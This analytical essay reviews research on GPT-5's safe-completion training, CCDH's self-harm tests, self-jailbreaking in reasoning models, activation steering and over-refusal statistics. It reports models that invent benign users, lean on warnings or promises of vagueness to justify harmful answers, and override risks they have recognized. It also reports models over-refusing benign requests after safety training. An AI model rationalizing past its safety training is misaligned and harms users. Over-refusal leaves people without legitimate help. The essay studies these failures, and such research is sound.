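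The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports safer responses in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request. This is often true of ambiguous prompts, so Astra may well do better than GPT-5.4 did, but the overview has no separate figure for high-level answers.

### Borderline health questions

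A second outside benchmark seems at first to show the opposite problem, too much caution. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on borderline health requests. They collected 2,306 harmful requests on subjects such as drug abuse, self-harm and medical misinformation, and had Kimi K2, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, rewrite them in harmless-looking forms. They kept the 31,920 prompts that at least four of seven moderation models passed. The hard set consists of the roughly 1,000 prompts that at least ten of the tested models refused.

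GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the hard set, more than the earlier OpenAI models o4-mini (60.3%) and GPT-4.1 (48.2%). This is odd because GPT-5 was trained to move beyond hard refusals. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused 81.1%, while Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused almost nothing.

The way Zhang and colleagues counted refusals may explain part of this. They searched for key phrases, so an answer that declines and then offers useful alternatives can count as a refusal, even though OpenAI's training rewards such answers. They also had xAI's Grok 4 grade the answers, and the "safe completion rate" is the share it rated both safe and at least partly helpful. GPT models had high refusal rates and high safe completion rates, which is hard to explain unless many of the refusals contained real help.

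The "benign" prompts are also not entirely innocent. Zhang and colleagues told Kimi K2 to keep the intention of the original request, avoid language that might trigger moderation, and use metaphor where the original was too sensitive. One resulting prompt is an ornately worded request for a scheme to alter the colours in images of skin lesions so that they support a false story. Fifteen models refused it, arguably rightly. Some of GPT-5's refusals probably reflect good judgment about a disguised request.

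Zhang and colleagues' benchmark can't confirm or refute the finding about high-level answers because, like OpenAI, they graded helpfulness only for safe answers. An overview that gave away too much would be left out of the count of partial answers, not recorded as a failed one. The benchmark does show that GPT-5 doesn't always give partial help. On the prompts that Grok 4 classed as dual-use, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tended to refuse, while Qwen-Max and Gemini 3 Pro answered more of them. In OpenSafeIntent, models hardly ever refused a dual-use prompt. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues selected their hard health prompts for being refused by many models, but neither result gives a general refusal rate for ambiguous requests.

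### Keeping the refusal and adding alternatives

If high-level answers are unreliable, a developer might prefer a model that clearly refuses and then offers an alternative. *ALTSTEER* tests a way to produce such answers without retraining the model. It uses activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal state while it writes. One direction is associated with refusing, and another with explaining and suggesting alternatives. The first starts strong and fades during the answer, while the second grows. The method steers the model only when its internal state already leans towards refusal, so performance on ordinary tasks such as mathematics barely changed.

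The researchers tested it on four collections of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the grader. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Leakage" is the share of answers offering an alternative that still contained something unsafe.

| Steering | Offers an alternative | Leakage | Offers a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Towards refusal only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
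| Towards alternatives only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Both, in sequence | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

Steering with both directions made safe alternatives nearly three times as common, but leaky alternatives grew faster, from about 2% of all answers to about 13% (the product of the first two columns). These figures leave out harmful answers that offered no alternative, so they don't measure total harm. Steering towards alternatives alone produced more leaks, so starting with a refusal evidently helped, but it didn't make the rest of the answer safe.

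The benefit also depends on the model. Qwen2.5 7B already offered safe alternatives in 84.3% of its answers, and steering lowered this to 83.1% and raised leakage from 6.1% to 8.0%.

These requests were mostly harmful on their face, so the leakage rates aren't comparable with the unsafe rates in OpenSafeIntent. But the experiment compares a model with itself, which neither benchmark does. When the researchers pushed Llama towards being constructive, more of its constructive answers leaked, and differences between models can't account for that. The researchers steered the model rather than training it, and training with a reward that penalises leaks might avoid the problem. Still, the result makes it more plausible that pressure to be helpful after a refusal reduces safety. It also shows that this effect doesn't depend on rationalization, because Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 aren't reasoning models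 and had no chain of thought in which to rationalize.

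## GPT-5's answers on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested GPT-5 on self-harm, eating disorders and drug use soon after the model's release, and concluded that it was less safe than its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH also claimed that safe completion prevented unsafe answers less effectively than the old refusals, and it urged EU regulators to intervene. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of safe-completion and refusal-trained models mostly covered illicit behaviour, and its listed topics did not include self-harm or eating disorders.

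### CCDH's comparison with GPT-4o

For its report *The Illusion of AI Safety*, CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The researchers then counted the answers that contained harmful content and those that encouraged the user to continue the conversation.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
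|---|---|---|
| Contained harmful content | 63 of 120 (53%) | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| Encouraged the user to continue | 99% | 9% |

GPT-5 answered some prompts that GPT-4o had refused, in some cases with detailed information about self-harm, disordered eating or getting illegal drugs. It often included a warning next to the risky content, but CCDH dismissed these warnings as a token gesture.

CCDH has a point, because adding a warning doesn't remove any information from the answer. But warnings may do more good in answers about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs than in answers about explosives. A person in distress might call a helpline mentioned in the warning, whereas someone planning an attack will ignore it.

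GPT-5 gave harmful answers to only 11 more prompts than GPT-4o. If the models had received separate sets of prompts, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if they were equally safe. Since they received the same prompts, the strength of the evidence depends on how often their results differed, which can't be determined from the totals. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer to 13 prompts and only GPT-4o did to 2, but a plausible one if the split was 31 to 20.

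The rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025), an earlier report on ChatGPT's answers on the same topics, classed more than half of 1,200 answers as harmful. Neither report estimates how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

The difference in encouragement, 99% against 9%, is far too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. Any offer that keeps the conversation going counts, whether to find a local support group or to draw up a stricter diet, so a model that ended every answer with an offer of further help would score 100%. Safe-completion training may contribute to such offers, since its helpfulness score gives credit for supporting the user's well-being as well as for doing what they asked, and a follow-up offer is an easy way to look supportive. CCDH blamed a design that favours user retention, and the figures fit both explanations.

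### OpenAI's reply

Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that OpenAI objected to CCDH's test because it was run before OpenAI updated the model in early October. OpenAI also objected that CCDH had used the API, the service through which other developers build on OpenAI's models, rather than ChatGPT, where OpenAI adds further protections.

The objection about timing limits how far the results apply to later versions of GPT-5, but it doesn't show that CCDH was wrong about the version people had been using since August.

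The objection about the API has some support. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited several companies' models and found that ChatGPT's app was safer than the API, though it cautioned that the effect of an app's extra protections is not always easy to interpret. CCDH's percentages may therefore be too high for ChatGPT. But the Centre also notes that every app built on a model inherits the model's baseline safety, so the API results matter to people who use those apps.

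The API is arguably a better place than the app to test safe-completion training, because a filter in the app could hide a bad answer that the training failed to prevent.

For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, CCDH researchers later opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The conversations gave them harmful content to report in a test of OpenAI's reporting system. Two conversations are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the problem also occurred in ChatGPT, not only in the API.

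A more serious weakness is that CCDH graded the answers itself while campaigning for stricter regulation of the company whose model wrote them. Its judgments may still be right, but grades from clinicians who didn't know which model had written each answer would have been more convincing.

The test also cannot show that safe-completion training caused the difference, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training, as do GPT-5 and o3. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to look for permitted help, so we would expect it to answer prompts that GPT-4o had refused. Finding out whether the reward made those extra answers harmful would require a matched pair of models like the one OpenAI trained.

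### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that responses that fell short of the desired behaviour dropped by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI also created two sets of test conversations. The emotional reliance set checks for forbidden content involving unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health set covers conversations where the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not break policy, the same metric as in OpenAI's other system cards.

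| Test set | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3 | 92.6 |

The August scores are low partly by design, because these tests also draw on cases that earlier models handled badly. Scores on such cases would probably improve somewhat even without better training, since a model that answers with some randomness won't fail on exactly the same cases each time. But the rise from 27.3% to 92.6% is much too large for that to be the main explanation.

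Self-harm violations fell by a little under half on both sets, and the updated model still broke policy in 11% of its answers on the instructions set. The test cases are deliberately hard, so the results need not match the 65% to 80% reduction that OpenAI reports overall. Still, the gains were smallest on the topic closest to CCDH's complaint. The addendum has no separate test for eating disorders or drug use.

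The August scores also lend CCDH some support. OpenAI's own grader marked almost a fifth of the earlier model's answers on the instructions set as policy violations. Both tests show a substantial problem in the model OpenAI released in August, though OpenAI's result doesn't confirm CCDH's 53%, which comes from different prompts and a different standard.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. This is compatible with CCDH's result because CCDH tested GPT-5 before the update, so GPT-5 could have started out worse than GPT-4o and become better with the update.

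### Why judging the answer alone is hard here

Removing detail generally makes an answer about weapons safer, but a model that removes it from drug advice to be careful may remove the part that protects people. Naming a combination that can stop a person breathing might save a life, while the warning "mixing drugs can be dangerous" protects hardly anyone. If the policy allows the specific warning, giving it is legitimate harm reduction.

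But someone who is suicidal might seek the same warning for the opposite reason. A daily calorie target can suit an adult whose doctor has recommended losing weight but worsen the illness of a teenager with anorexia. Safe-completion training works best when one answer is acceptable for everyone who might be asking, as GPT-5's answer to the fireworks request was meant to be. On these topics, there may be no useful answer that is acceptable for everyone.

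OpenAI's reward model takes the user's prompt as input along with the answer, so it can penalise a diet plan written for someone who mentions an eating disorder. But people with eating disorders often hide them, and the reward model can't account for what the prompt leaves out. It therefore has to give one safety score to an answer that will help some readers and hurt others. Suppose that, of 100 people who send the same question, 95 would benefit from a frank answer and 5 would come to serious harm. The right score depends on how to weigh the 95 against the 5, and the policy should specify this because a closer reading of the answer can't settle it.

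Meaningful facilitation, OpenAI's threshold for illicit behaviour, would also fit these topics badly. It concerns whether an answer lowers a barrier to doing harm, but a person at risk of self-harm often already has the relevant information. An answer may harm them by making the act seem normal or by agreeing that things are hopeless, even if it contains no instructions. OpenAI's emotional reliance test goes beyond checking for forbidden information because it assesses the kind of relationship an answer encourages.

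Outside graders face the same difficulty. A grader who counts all practical information about drug use as harmful will include advice that public-health services give out every day, while one who accepts anything presented as harm reduction can pass a dangerous answer because it uses the right vocabulary. CCDH's 53% and OpenAI's policy scores both depend on what the graders counted as harmful, and a clinician might apply a different standard from either.

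### What the answers reveal about the reasoning

Readers can't tell from the published answers whether the model used a warning as its excuse for giving dangerous content, even when an answer contains both and looks as if it did.

At least three processes could produce the same text. The model might conclude that the policy forbids the content, then justify including it by adding a warning, which would be harm-reduction rationalization. It might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the policy allows the information with a warning. Or it might add a warning automatically because it has learned that answers on these topics contain them. GPT-5 Instant, the fast chat model in OpenAI's addendum, would produce little reasoning to inspect, even for someone with OpenAI's access.

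Without access to the hidden reasoning, outsiders could still test whether the warning serves as the model's justification by sending the same prompts with an added instruction to leave out all warnings. If it does, the model should refuse more often or give less detail. If the model gives the same content without the warning, the warning was probably just routine. This evidence would be indirect, since the instruction might itself make the model more likely to refuse. CCDH's results show that GPT-5 gave answers that CCDH's graders considered dangerous, but not whether the model's reasoning included a justification for giving them.

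### The October 2026 limits on weapons information

A year later, OpenAI changed what ChatGPT may say about a different subject, violence. The company announced the limits on 30 October 2026 in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens* and said they would begin rolling out within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) sets out the changes, which differ by user:

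- For everyone, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even where other websites have it. It will not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did.
- For users whose recent chats show warning signs of violence, it will be more cautious with any information that they could misuse. OpenAI is working to extend this to everyone it predicts is under 18.
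- For teenagers, it will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even when nothing suggests violent intent.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

The limit on past attacks changes which partial answers ChatGPT can give, but doesn't bring back refusal of the whole subject. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs. The limit applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, which makes it more strictly output-centric than the policy it tightens. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had emphasised training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical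 or political discussion of violence from conversations that were turning dangerous. The new limit applies to reconstructions of attacks regardless of that distinction.

A rule like this also leaves less room for rationalization. A model can't justify a reconstruction by inferring that the user is a historian or noting that the details are already online, because neither fact changes what the policy allows. It could still justify a detailed account by classifying it as a summary instead of a reconstruction.

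The rule for teenagers comes closer to refusal. If a 15-year-old asks a practical question about how a weapon works, ChatGPT may have little to offer except a redirection. It can still help teenagers de-escalate violence, find support or talk to a trusted adult, so a good answer would resemble the third of OpenAI's response modes, a refusal with alternatives. Ending the conversation goes further than a refusal because it offers the user no other help in that chat. These changes are compatible with safe-completion training, since they concern what ChatGPT may say, not how OpenAI rewards its models. OpenAI could enforce the limits with new policy text, extra training or filters in the app.

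Treating teenagers differently partly solves the problem that the same answer reaches two kinds of reader. OpenAI can set stricter limits for teenagers, who are more likely to come to harm, and give adults more information. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users in a separate version of ChatGPT if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. But age is a crude guide to risk, since an adult with an eating disorder still gets the adult version.

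Early results for the teen version were poor on the topics CCDH had tested. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, drew on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, the parent accounts received no alerts. The institute found that some protections had become worse with the new version. Its assessment came before the weapons limits, so it did not test them.

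OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how effective its safeguards are. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company has not committed to publishing how many chats ChatGPT ends or how often its age prediction is wrong. The age prediction error rate matters because a teenager mistaken for an adult misses the stricter limits, and an adult mistaken for a teenager loses access to information until they verify their age.

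## Self-jailbreaking: rationalization without safe-completion training

Outsiders can't read GPT-5's full chain of thought, but they can read the reasoning of open-weight models. Some of these models reason their way to harmful answers even without safe-completion training. Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach of Brown University described this behaviour in *Self-Jailbreaking* in October 2025. The user asks a plainly harmful question, and the model invents the kind of cover story that a user often supplies in an ordinary jailbreak.

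### Harmless training, harmful answers

Yong and Bach studied reasoning models that developers had built from safety-trained chat models by training them further on mathematics, science or code. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and included distilled DeepSeek models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron. Some developers had used supervised fine-tuning, some reinforcement learning, and some both.

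Each model answered the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, with its reasoning capped at 500 tokens. GPT-5 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. It also marked every sentence of reasoning in which the model understood that the request was harmful but made an excuse for helping. To check these marks, Yong and Bach labelled 250 chains of thought by hand, nearly 8,300 sentences. They found self-jailbreaking in 93.9% of the chains that GPT-5 had flagged for it, and GPT-5 had flagged 93.0% of the chains in which they found it.

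The original chat models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models built from them did so for 60% to 95%. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the reasoning models' unsafe answers followed at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, which leaves 40% to 80% that followed none.

The threshold for "unsafe" was low: any score above 1 counted, and a 2 covers vague guidance or a single useful detail. Some of these answers may therefore have been no more detailed than the overviews OpenAI allows on restricted topics, although requests this blatant would usually call for a refusal. But the low threshold doesn't account for the result, because the same threshold applied to the original models, and in the cases Yong and Bach examined most closely, about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details.

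The models could still recognize harm. They classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether each one was safe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models also identified the request as harmful and illegal in their chain of thought.

The models did not copy their excuses from the new training data either. One family, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the common excuse phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples. The original chat model could presumably already produce such arguments, and the reasoning training gave it an opportunity to use them.

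### The excuses closest to harm reduction

Yong and Bach sorted a sample of 100 self-jailbreaking chains into six types by hand. Among the most common were assuming the user meant well, treating the request as hypothetical, and citing a possible benefit of helping. The other three were speculating about legal exceptions, assuming an educational purpose, and assuming a fictional one.

Most of these six types are motivated reasoning but not harm-reduction rationalization. A model that decides the user must be a security professional has dismissed the danger, whereas a model that makes a harm-reduction argument accepts that the danger is real. The appeal to good outcomes is the closest of the six to harm-reduction rationalization.

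In one of Yong and Bach's longer examples, a user asks the seven-billion-parameter s1.1 model how to create a website promoting white supremacy. The model first suggests that the user may be curious or writing a story. It then plans to provide "general information" on how someone might build such a site while stressing that the content is illegal and harmful, "so that the user is aware of the risks". This plan combines two rationalizations, that the answer will stay high-level and that a warning makes it acceptable. The answer condemns the idea, but then gives a step-by-step guide, starting with choosing a domain name, instead of general information.

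Mao, Zhang and colleagues counted warnings as a separate type in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, which appeared in the same month. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests that includes many jailbreaks. One model classified each answer as harmful or not, and another classified whether the reasoning had identified the risk. They then sorted the cases in which a model's reasoning had identified the risk but its answer was still harmful.

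In all five models with a breakdown, the most common type was "warning", where the model assumes that a disclaimer makes the answer acceptable. It accounted for 57% to 59% of cases. "Benign reframing" of the user's intent accounted for 37% to 41%, and confused logic for the rest. The five models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the warning excuse was already widespread in models that OpenAI had not trained.

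The prompts make this result a little less clear-cut, because in a jailbreak the user may supply the cover story. A model that accepts that story has been deceived by the user at least as much as it has persuaded itself.

The labels closest to rationalization in Kakkar and colleagues' *HarmThoughts* collection are "performative safety", for disclaimers, and "refusal suppression", for overriding a refusal. They apply to only 1.2% and 0.5% of sentences, compared with 39% for supplying harmful knowledge, but a single excuse can be enough for a model to comply.

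The second label also applies to some harm-reduction arguments. In one example, the researchers prompted Mistral-7B, an ordinary chat model, to reason in writing about a user's request for instructions for a self-harm device. The model wrote that the person needed professional help, then continued, "However, for the sake of this question, I will provide general advice." It recommended seeking help, then gave practical instructions.

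The three studies seem to disagree about how often models make excuses before giving harmful answers, mostly because they count different things.

| Study | What counts | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | At least one sentence that rationalizes helping | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Mao and colleagues | The model identifies the risk, then overrides that judgment | Nearly 80%; 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1 |
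| Kakkar and colleagues | A sentence that disables a safeguard or justifies helping, within five sentences before the first harmful content | About 16% for OpenThinker-7B and 25% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model |

Mao and colleagues appear to count nearly every harmful answer a model gives after recognizing a risk as self-jailbreaking, so their figure probably overstates rationalization in the narrower sense. Kakkar and colleagues look only at the sentences just before the harmful content, so they miss excuses the model made earlier. Yong and Bach's measure is the closest to rationalization as defined here, but it mostly counts cases where the model invents innocent users and settings. None of the three schemes has a separate label for a model's promise to keep its answer general, the excuse that safe-completion training seems most likely to encourage.

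### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach also looked for traces of self-jailbreaking in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They wanted to measure the model's tendency to comply and how harmful it seemed to rate the request. They worked mainly with the seven-billion-parameter s1.1 model.

1. They wrote pairs of opposing instructions, such as "always provide the information" and "always decline", and gave them to the original chat model along with 100 questions from XSTest.
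2. They averaged the model's activations over its responses and used the contrast between the two sets to get a compliance direction, v, at each layer.
3. They obtained a second direction, for perceived harmfulness, from instructions to classify every request as harmful or every request as harmless.
4. They scored the reasoning model's activation h at a given point in the text by how far it lies along a direction: score = (h · v) / ‖V‖. Here ‖V‖ is a single length calculated from the directions at all layers, which makes the layers comparable.

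The two directions are nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions would score 1). A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still tend to comply.

At the last token of the prompt, before the reasoning model had written anything, it already scored strongly positive on compliance, while the chat model it was trained from scored strongly negative. The mathematics training had apparently weakened the model's disposition to refuse without removing its knowledge of what is harmful.

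In 102 hand-labelled cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by a further 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by a further 2.9, in units that have no meaning outside the experiment. For comparison, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite each of these sentences, starting from the point just before it, until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking. The replacements hardly changed either score. Sentences that assumed the user was benign lowered perceived harmfulness the most, by 4.1, while those that speculated about the law lowered it by only 1.9.

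This is good evidence that the excuse changes the model's internal state, since everything before it was the same. It doesn't show that the excuse changes the answer, because Yong and Bach report how the replacement sentences changed the two scores but not how many of the answers became refusals.

They did look at answers in a steering experiment. Right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, they added a multiple of the harmfulness direction to the model's activations (h + αv, where α sets the strength). The model refused more often as α increased. In the white supremacy example, it wrote that the user might be planning something illegal, and declined. Steering against the compliance direction also produced more refusals.

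Steering a model's internal state can make it refuse even after it has made an excuse for complying, so the excuse doesn't commit it to helping. But the same steering might make the model refuse whether or not it had made an excuse, so this result is weaker evidence that the excuse caused the model to comply.

There is also some direct evidence that the self-jailbreaking sentences themselves affect compliance. When Yong and Bach appended them to the harmful requests, the original chat model and safety-trained models from other families became more likely to answer. In that position, though, the sentences look like part of the user's message, and a model may give more weight to a user's claim to be a researcher than to its own guess that the user might be one.

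### Repairing the damage with fifty examples

The failure was easy to reduce. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from the original chat model, adding 50 safety reasoning examples from *STAR-1* to the 1,000 science and mathematics problems. Unsafe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model's reasoning scores did not drop. A Llama model improved almost as much, from 81.7% to 8.1%.

Disguised requests remained harder to handle safely. On WildJailbreak, the repaired s1.1 model still gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. The Llama model did so 24.6% of the time, and using all 1,000 *STAR-1* examples lowered that only to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety training needs to include disguised requests, since adding more blatant ones helps little.

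They also did not test for over-refusal. This matters because Ri and colleagues later trained four reasoning models on the full *STAR-1* set, tested them on difficult harmful and benign prompts, and found that the set can cause a lot of over-refusal.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before → after | Refused benign requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% |
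| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

Three of the models became more cautious with everything, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b became much more willing to help with harmful requests. It initially had the strongest safety behaviour, and imitating another model's reasoning may have displaced that behaviour. Mixing fifty examples into a larger training set might do less damage than a separate round of training on 1,000, but that needs testing before anyone concludes that the problem is easy to fix.

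The repaired s1.1 model also continued to produce self-jailbreaking reasoning, which preceded about 37% of its safe answers. It refused despite this reasoning, and its compliance score had dropped. Yong and Bach's headline self-jailbreaking rate would exclude these cases because it counts only self-jailbreaking that ends in an unsafe answer.

Some of the 37% may not be excuses. In Yong and Bach's example, a user asks how to create a virus that infects a computer as it starts up. The model considers explaining what such a virus is without teaching anyone to make one, decides that this wouldn't help the user, and refuses. Considering such an explanation looks like a search for a loophole under refusal training, but it is roughly what OpenAI wants the model to do under safe-completion training. Anyone who uses a detector like this one on GPT-5's reasoning would first have to adjust it to account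 for what OpenAI's policy allows.

Mao and colleagues found that training a model on its own rationalizations is risky, even when the training example goes on to correct them. One of their methods keeps the model's flawed reasoning, adds a self-check that points out the mistake, and ends with a safe answer. Normally, the model is trained to reproduce only the self-check and the answer. When they also trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the flawed reasoning, the attack success rate rose from 8.0% to 22.4% on WildJailbreak and from 26.8% to 59.8% for PAIR attacks. This supports OpenAI's decision to give its judge access to the reasoning when selecting fine-tuning examples for o1.

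### Does the reasoning decide the answer or justify it?

If a model decides to help before it starts to reason, the justifications in its reasoning can't have caused that decision. They would still be rationalizations, perhaps in the strictest sense, but removing them might not make the answers any safer.

Ri and colleagues' work suggests an early decision, since their classifier could usually predict a refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning. The first word alone was almost useless for predicting refusals, so the classifier wasn't relying on a telltale opening such as "Sorry". The signal became strong only as the model reached the end of the prompt, which agrees with Yong and Bach's finding that the s1.1 model already leaned towards compliance at that point.

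However, being able to predict a decision doesn't mean it has already been made. Someone who reads only the job applications may guess most hiring decisions correctly, even if a good interview can still change one.

Ri and colleagues therefore also tested whether particular passages of reasoning changed the outcome. They had each model reason four times about each of 500 prompts, and used three other AI models to label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. They then looked for swings between refusal and compliance. An excuse that follows an acknowledgement of risk would normally appear as a swing towards compliance. For each swing, they cut the reasoning off just before and just after it, generated 100 final answers from each point, and compared the number of refusals.

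Most of what looks like deliberation about safety doesn't change the answer. Only 15% to 34% of the chains contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer. In about three-quarters of the swings, at least 95% of the answers already came out the same way before the swing. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the text suggested.

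This test measures answers, which Yong and Bach's replacement experiment did not. However, it covers swings in both directions rather than excuses specifically. It also used different models, and 100 answers on each side are too few to detect small effects.

In another experiment, Ri and colleagues found that a short sentence at the start of the reasoning can often change whether a model complies or refuses. When they began Olmo-3-7B-Think's reasoning with "Let's think about safety first," harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of benign requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The sentence made the model more cautious in general without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

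In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked the signal through the whole chain of thought in seven reasoning models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they trained a classifier on internal states to estimate after every token whether the final answer would be harmful, then based their prediction on the shape of the resulting curve.

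The classifier's predictions of harm gradually improved with more of the reasoning. In mathematics, a similar classifier predicted wrong answers almost as well from the first 5% of the reasoning as from all of it. The most useful features for predicting harm mostly described where the curve ended, while those for mathematics mostly described how much it fluctuated.

This may not contradict Ri and colleagues' picture of an early decision, because the two groups predicted different things. Ri and colleagues predicted whether the model would refuse, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted whether its answer would be harmful. A model might decide early to help and work out only later how much to reveal. A classifier could also improve with more text because it gets a clearer view of a decision the model made at the start, but then one might expect the same gradual improvement in mathematics,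 which didn't occur.

That possibility matters for safe-completion training, where a model must often choose between a careful overview and one that reveals too much. A simple split between refusal and compliance counts both as compliance. The written reasoning could therefore strongly influence how dangerous the help is, even if it has little influence on whether the model helps. Neither study measured the level of detail, so this remains a conjecture.

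*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several partly safety-trained reasoning models, the internal signal for refusal stayed strong through the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close it. Those tokens are the same for every request and contain no argument. The model's rationalizations may therefore matter less to the loss of refusal here than the switch from reasoning to answering.

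Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that the reasoning and the answer did not match in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. Other language models that predicted harmful answers from the chain of thought generally did worse than the classifiers that read internal states. Counting written excuses will therefore miss some harmful answers and include some excuses that had no effect.

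The experiments suggest that a model is usually inclined to comply or refuse by the time it has read the request, and that the first few sentences of its reasoning can still change this. Later excuses mostly follow the existing inclination. Yong and Bach's results fit this account better than their phrase "reason themselves out of safety alignment" might suggest. Their models were inclined to comply before reasoning, many gave harmful answers without any excuse, and the repaired model kept making excuses but refused. The excuses did shift the model's internal state, so they probably contributed to compliance in borderline cases, but they don't seem to be the main reason these models became unsafe.

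### What this implies for GPT-5

Models can rationalize without safe-completion training. Developers who trained models on mathematics problems unintentionally produced a lot of rationalization, including the kind that seems most characteristic of safe completions, in which the model gives a warning and then answers.

But safe-completion training could still make rationalization more likely, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though people who have never smoked sometimes get it. The rates from these studies can't serve as a baseline for GPT-5, because most of the models' further training contained no safety examples, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5 extensively on safety. If 50 examples can restore most refusals of blatant requests, GPT-5 should fail on such requests far less often than the s1.1 model did.

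The requests also differ from the dual-use requests that matter most for safe completions. Yong and Bach chose requests that a model should clearly refuse, so any argument for helping was bad. On a dual-use request, some arguments for partial help are correct, and the safe-completion reward favours a model that finds them. The self-jailbreaking models had no incentive to find arguments for helping, unlike models that researchers have rewarded for breaking a stated rule.

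Given the evidence on timing, a comparison of matched models should count both unsafe partial answers and excuses. If excuses mostly follow an inclination the model already has, the safe-completion reward could increase either one without increasing the other. Researchers could then rewrite or remove the excuses in each model's reasoning and regenerate the answers to see how many of the unsafe ones depended on the excuses.

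## Rewarding models for breaking a rule: two experiments on motivated reasoning

Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models made excuses even though no reward encouraged them to. Two other teams deliberately rewarded a model for doing something that a written rule forbids. In both experiments, the models learned to break the rule, and they often discussed the rule in their reasoning and made excuses for breaking it.

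### The reward first, then the rule

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model, to write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it for one kind of behaviour. They added a constitution to the model's system prompt only after this training. The constitution was a list of written principles that called for the opposite behaviour. They did this in five settings.

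| What the reward favoured | What the constitution called for |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Weighing intent and risk, and avoiding harm |
| The safe option in a gamble | The risky option |
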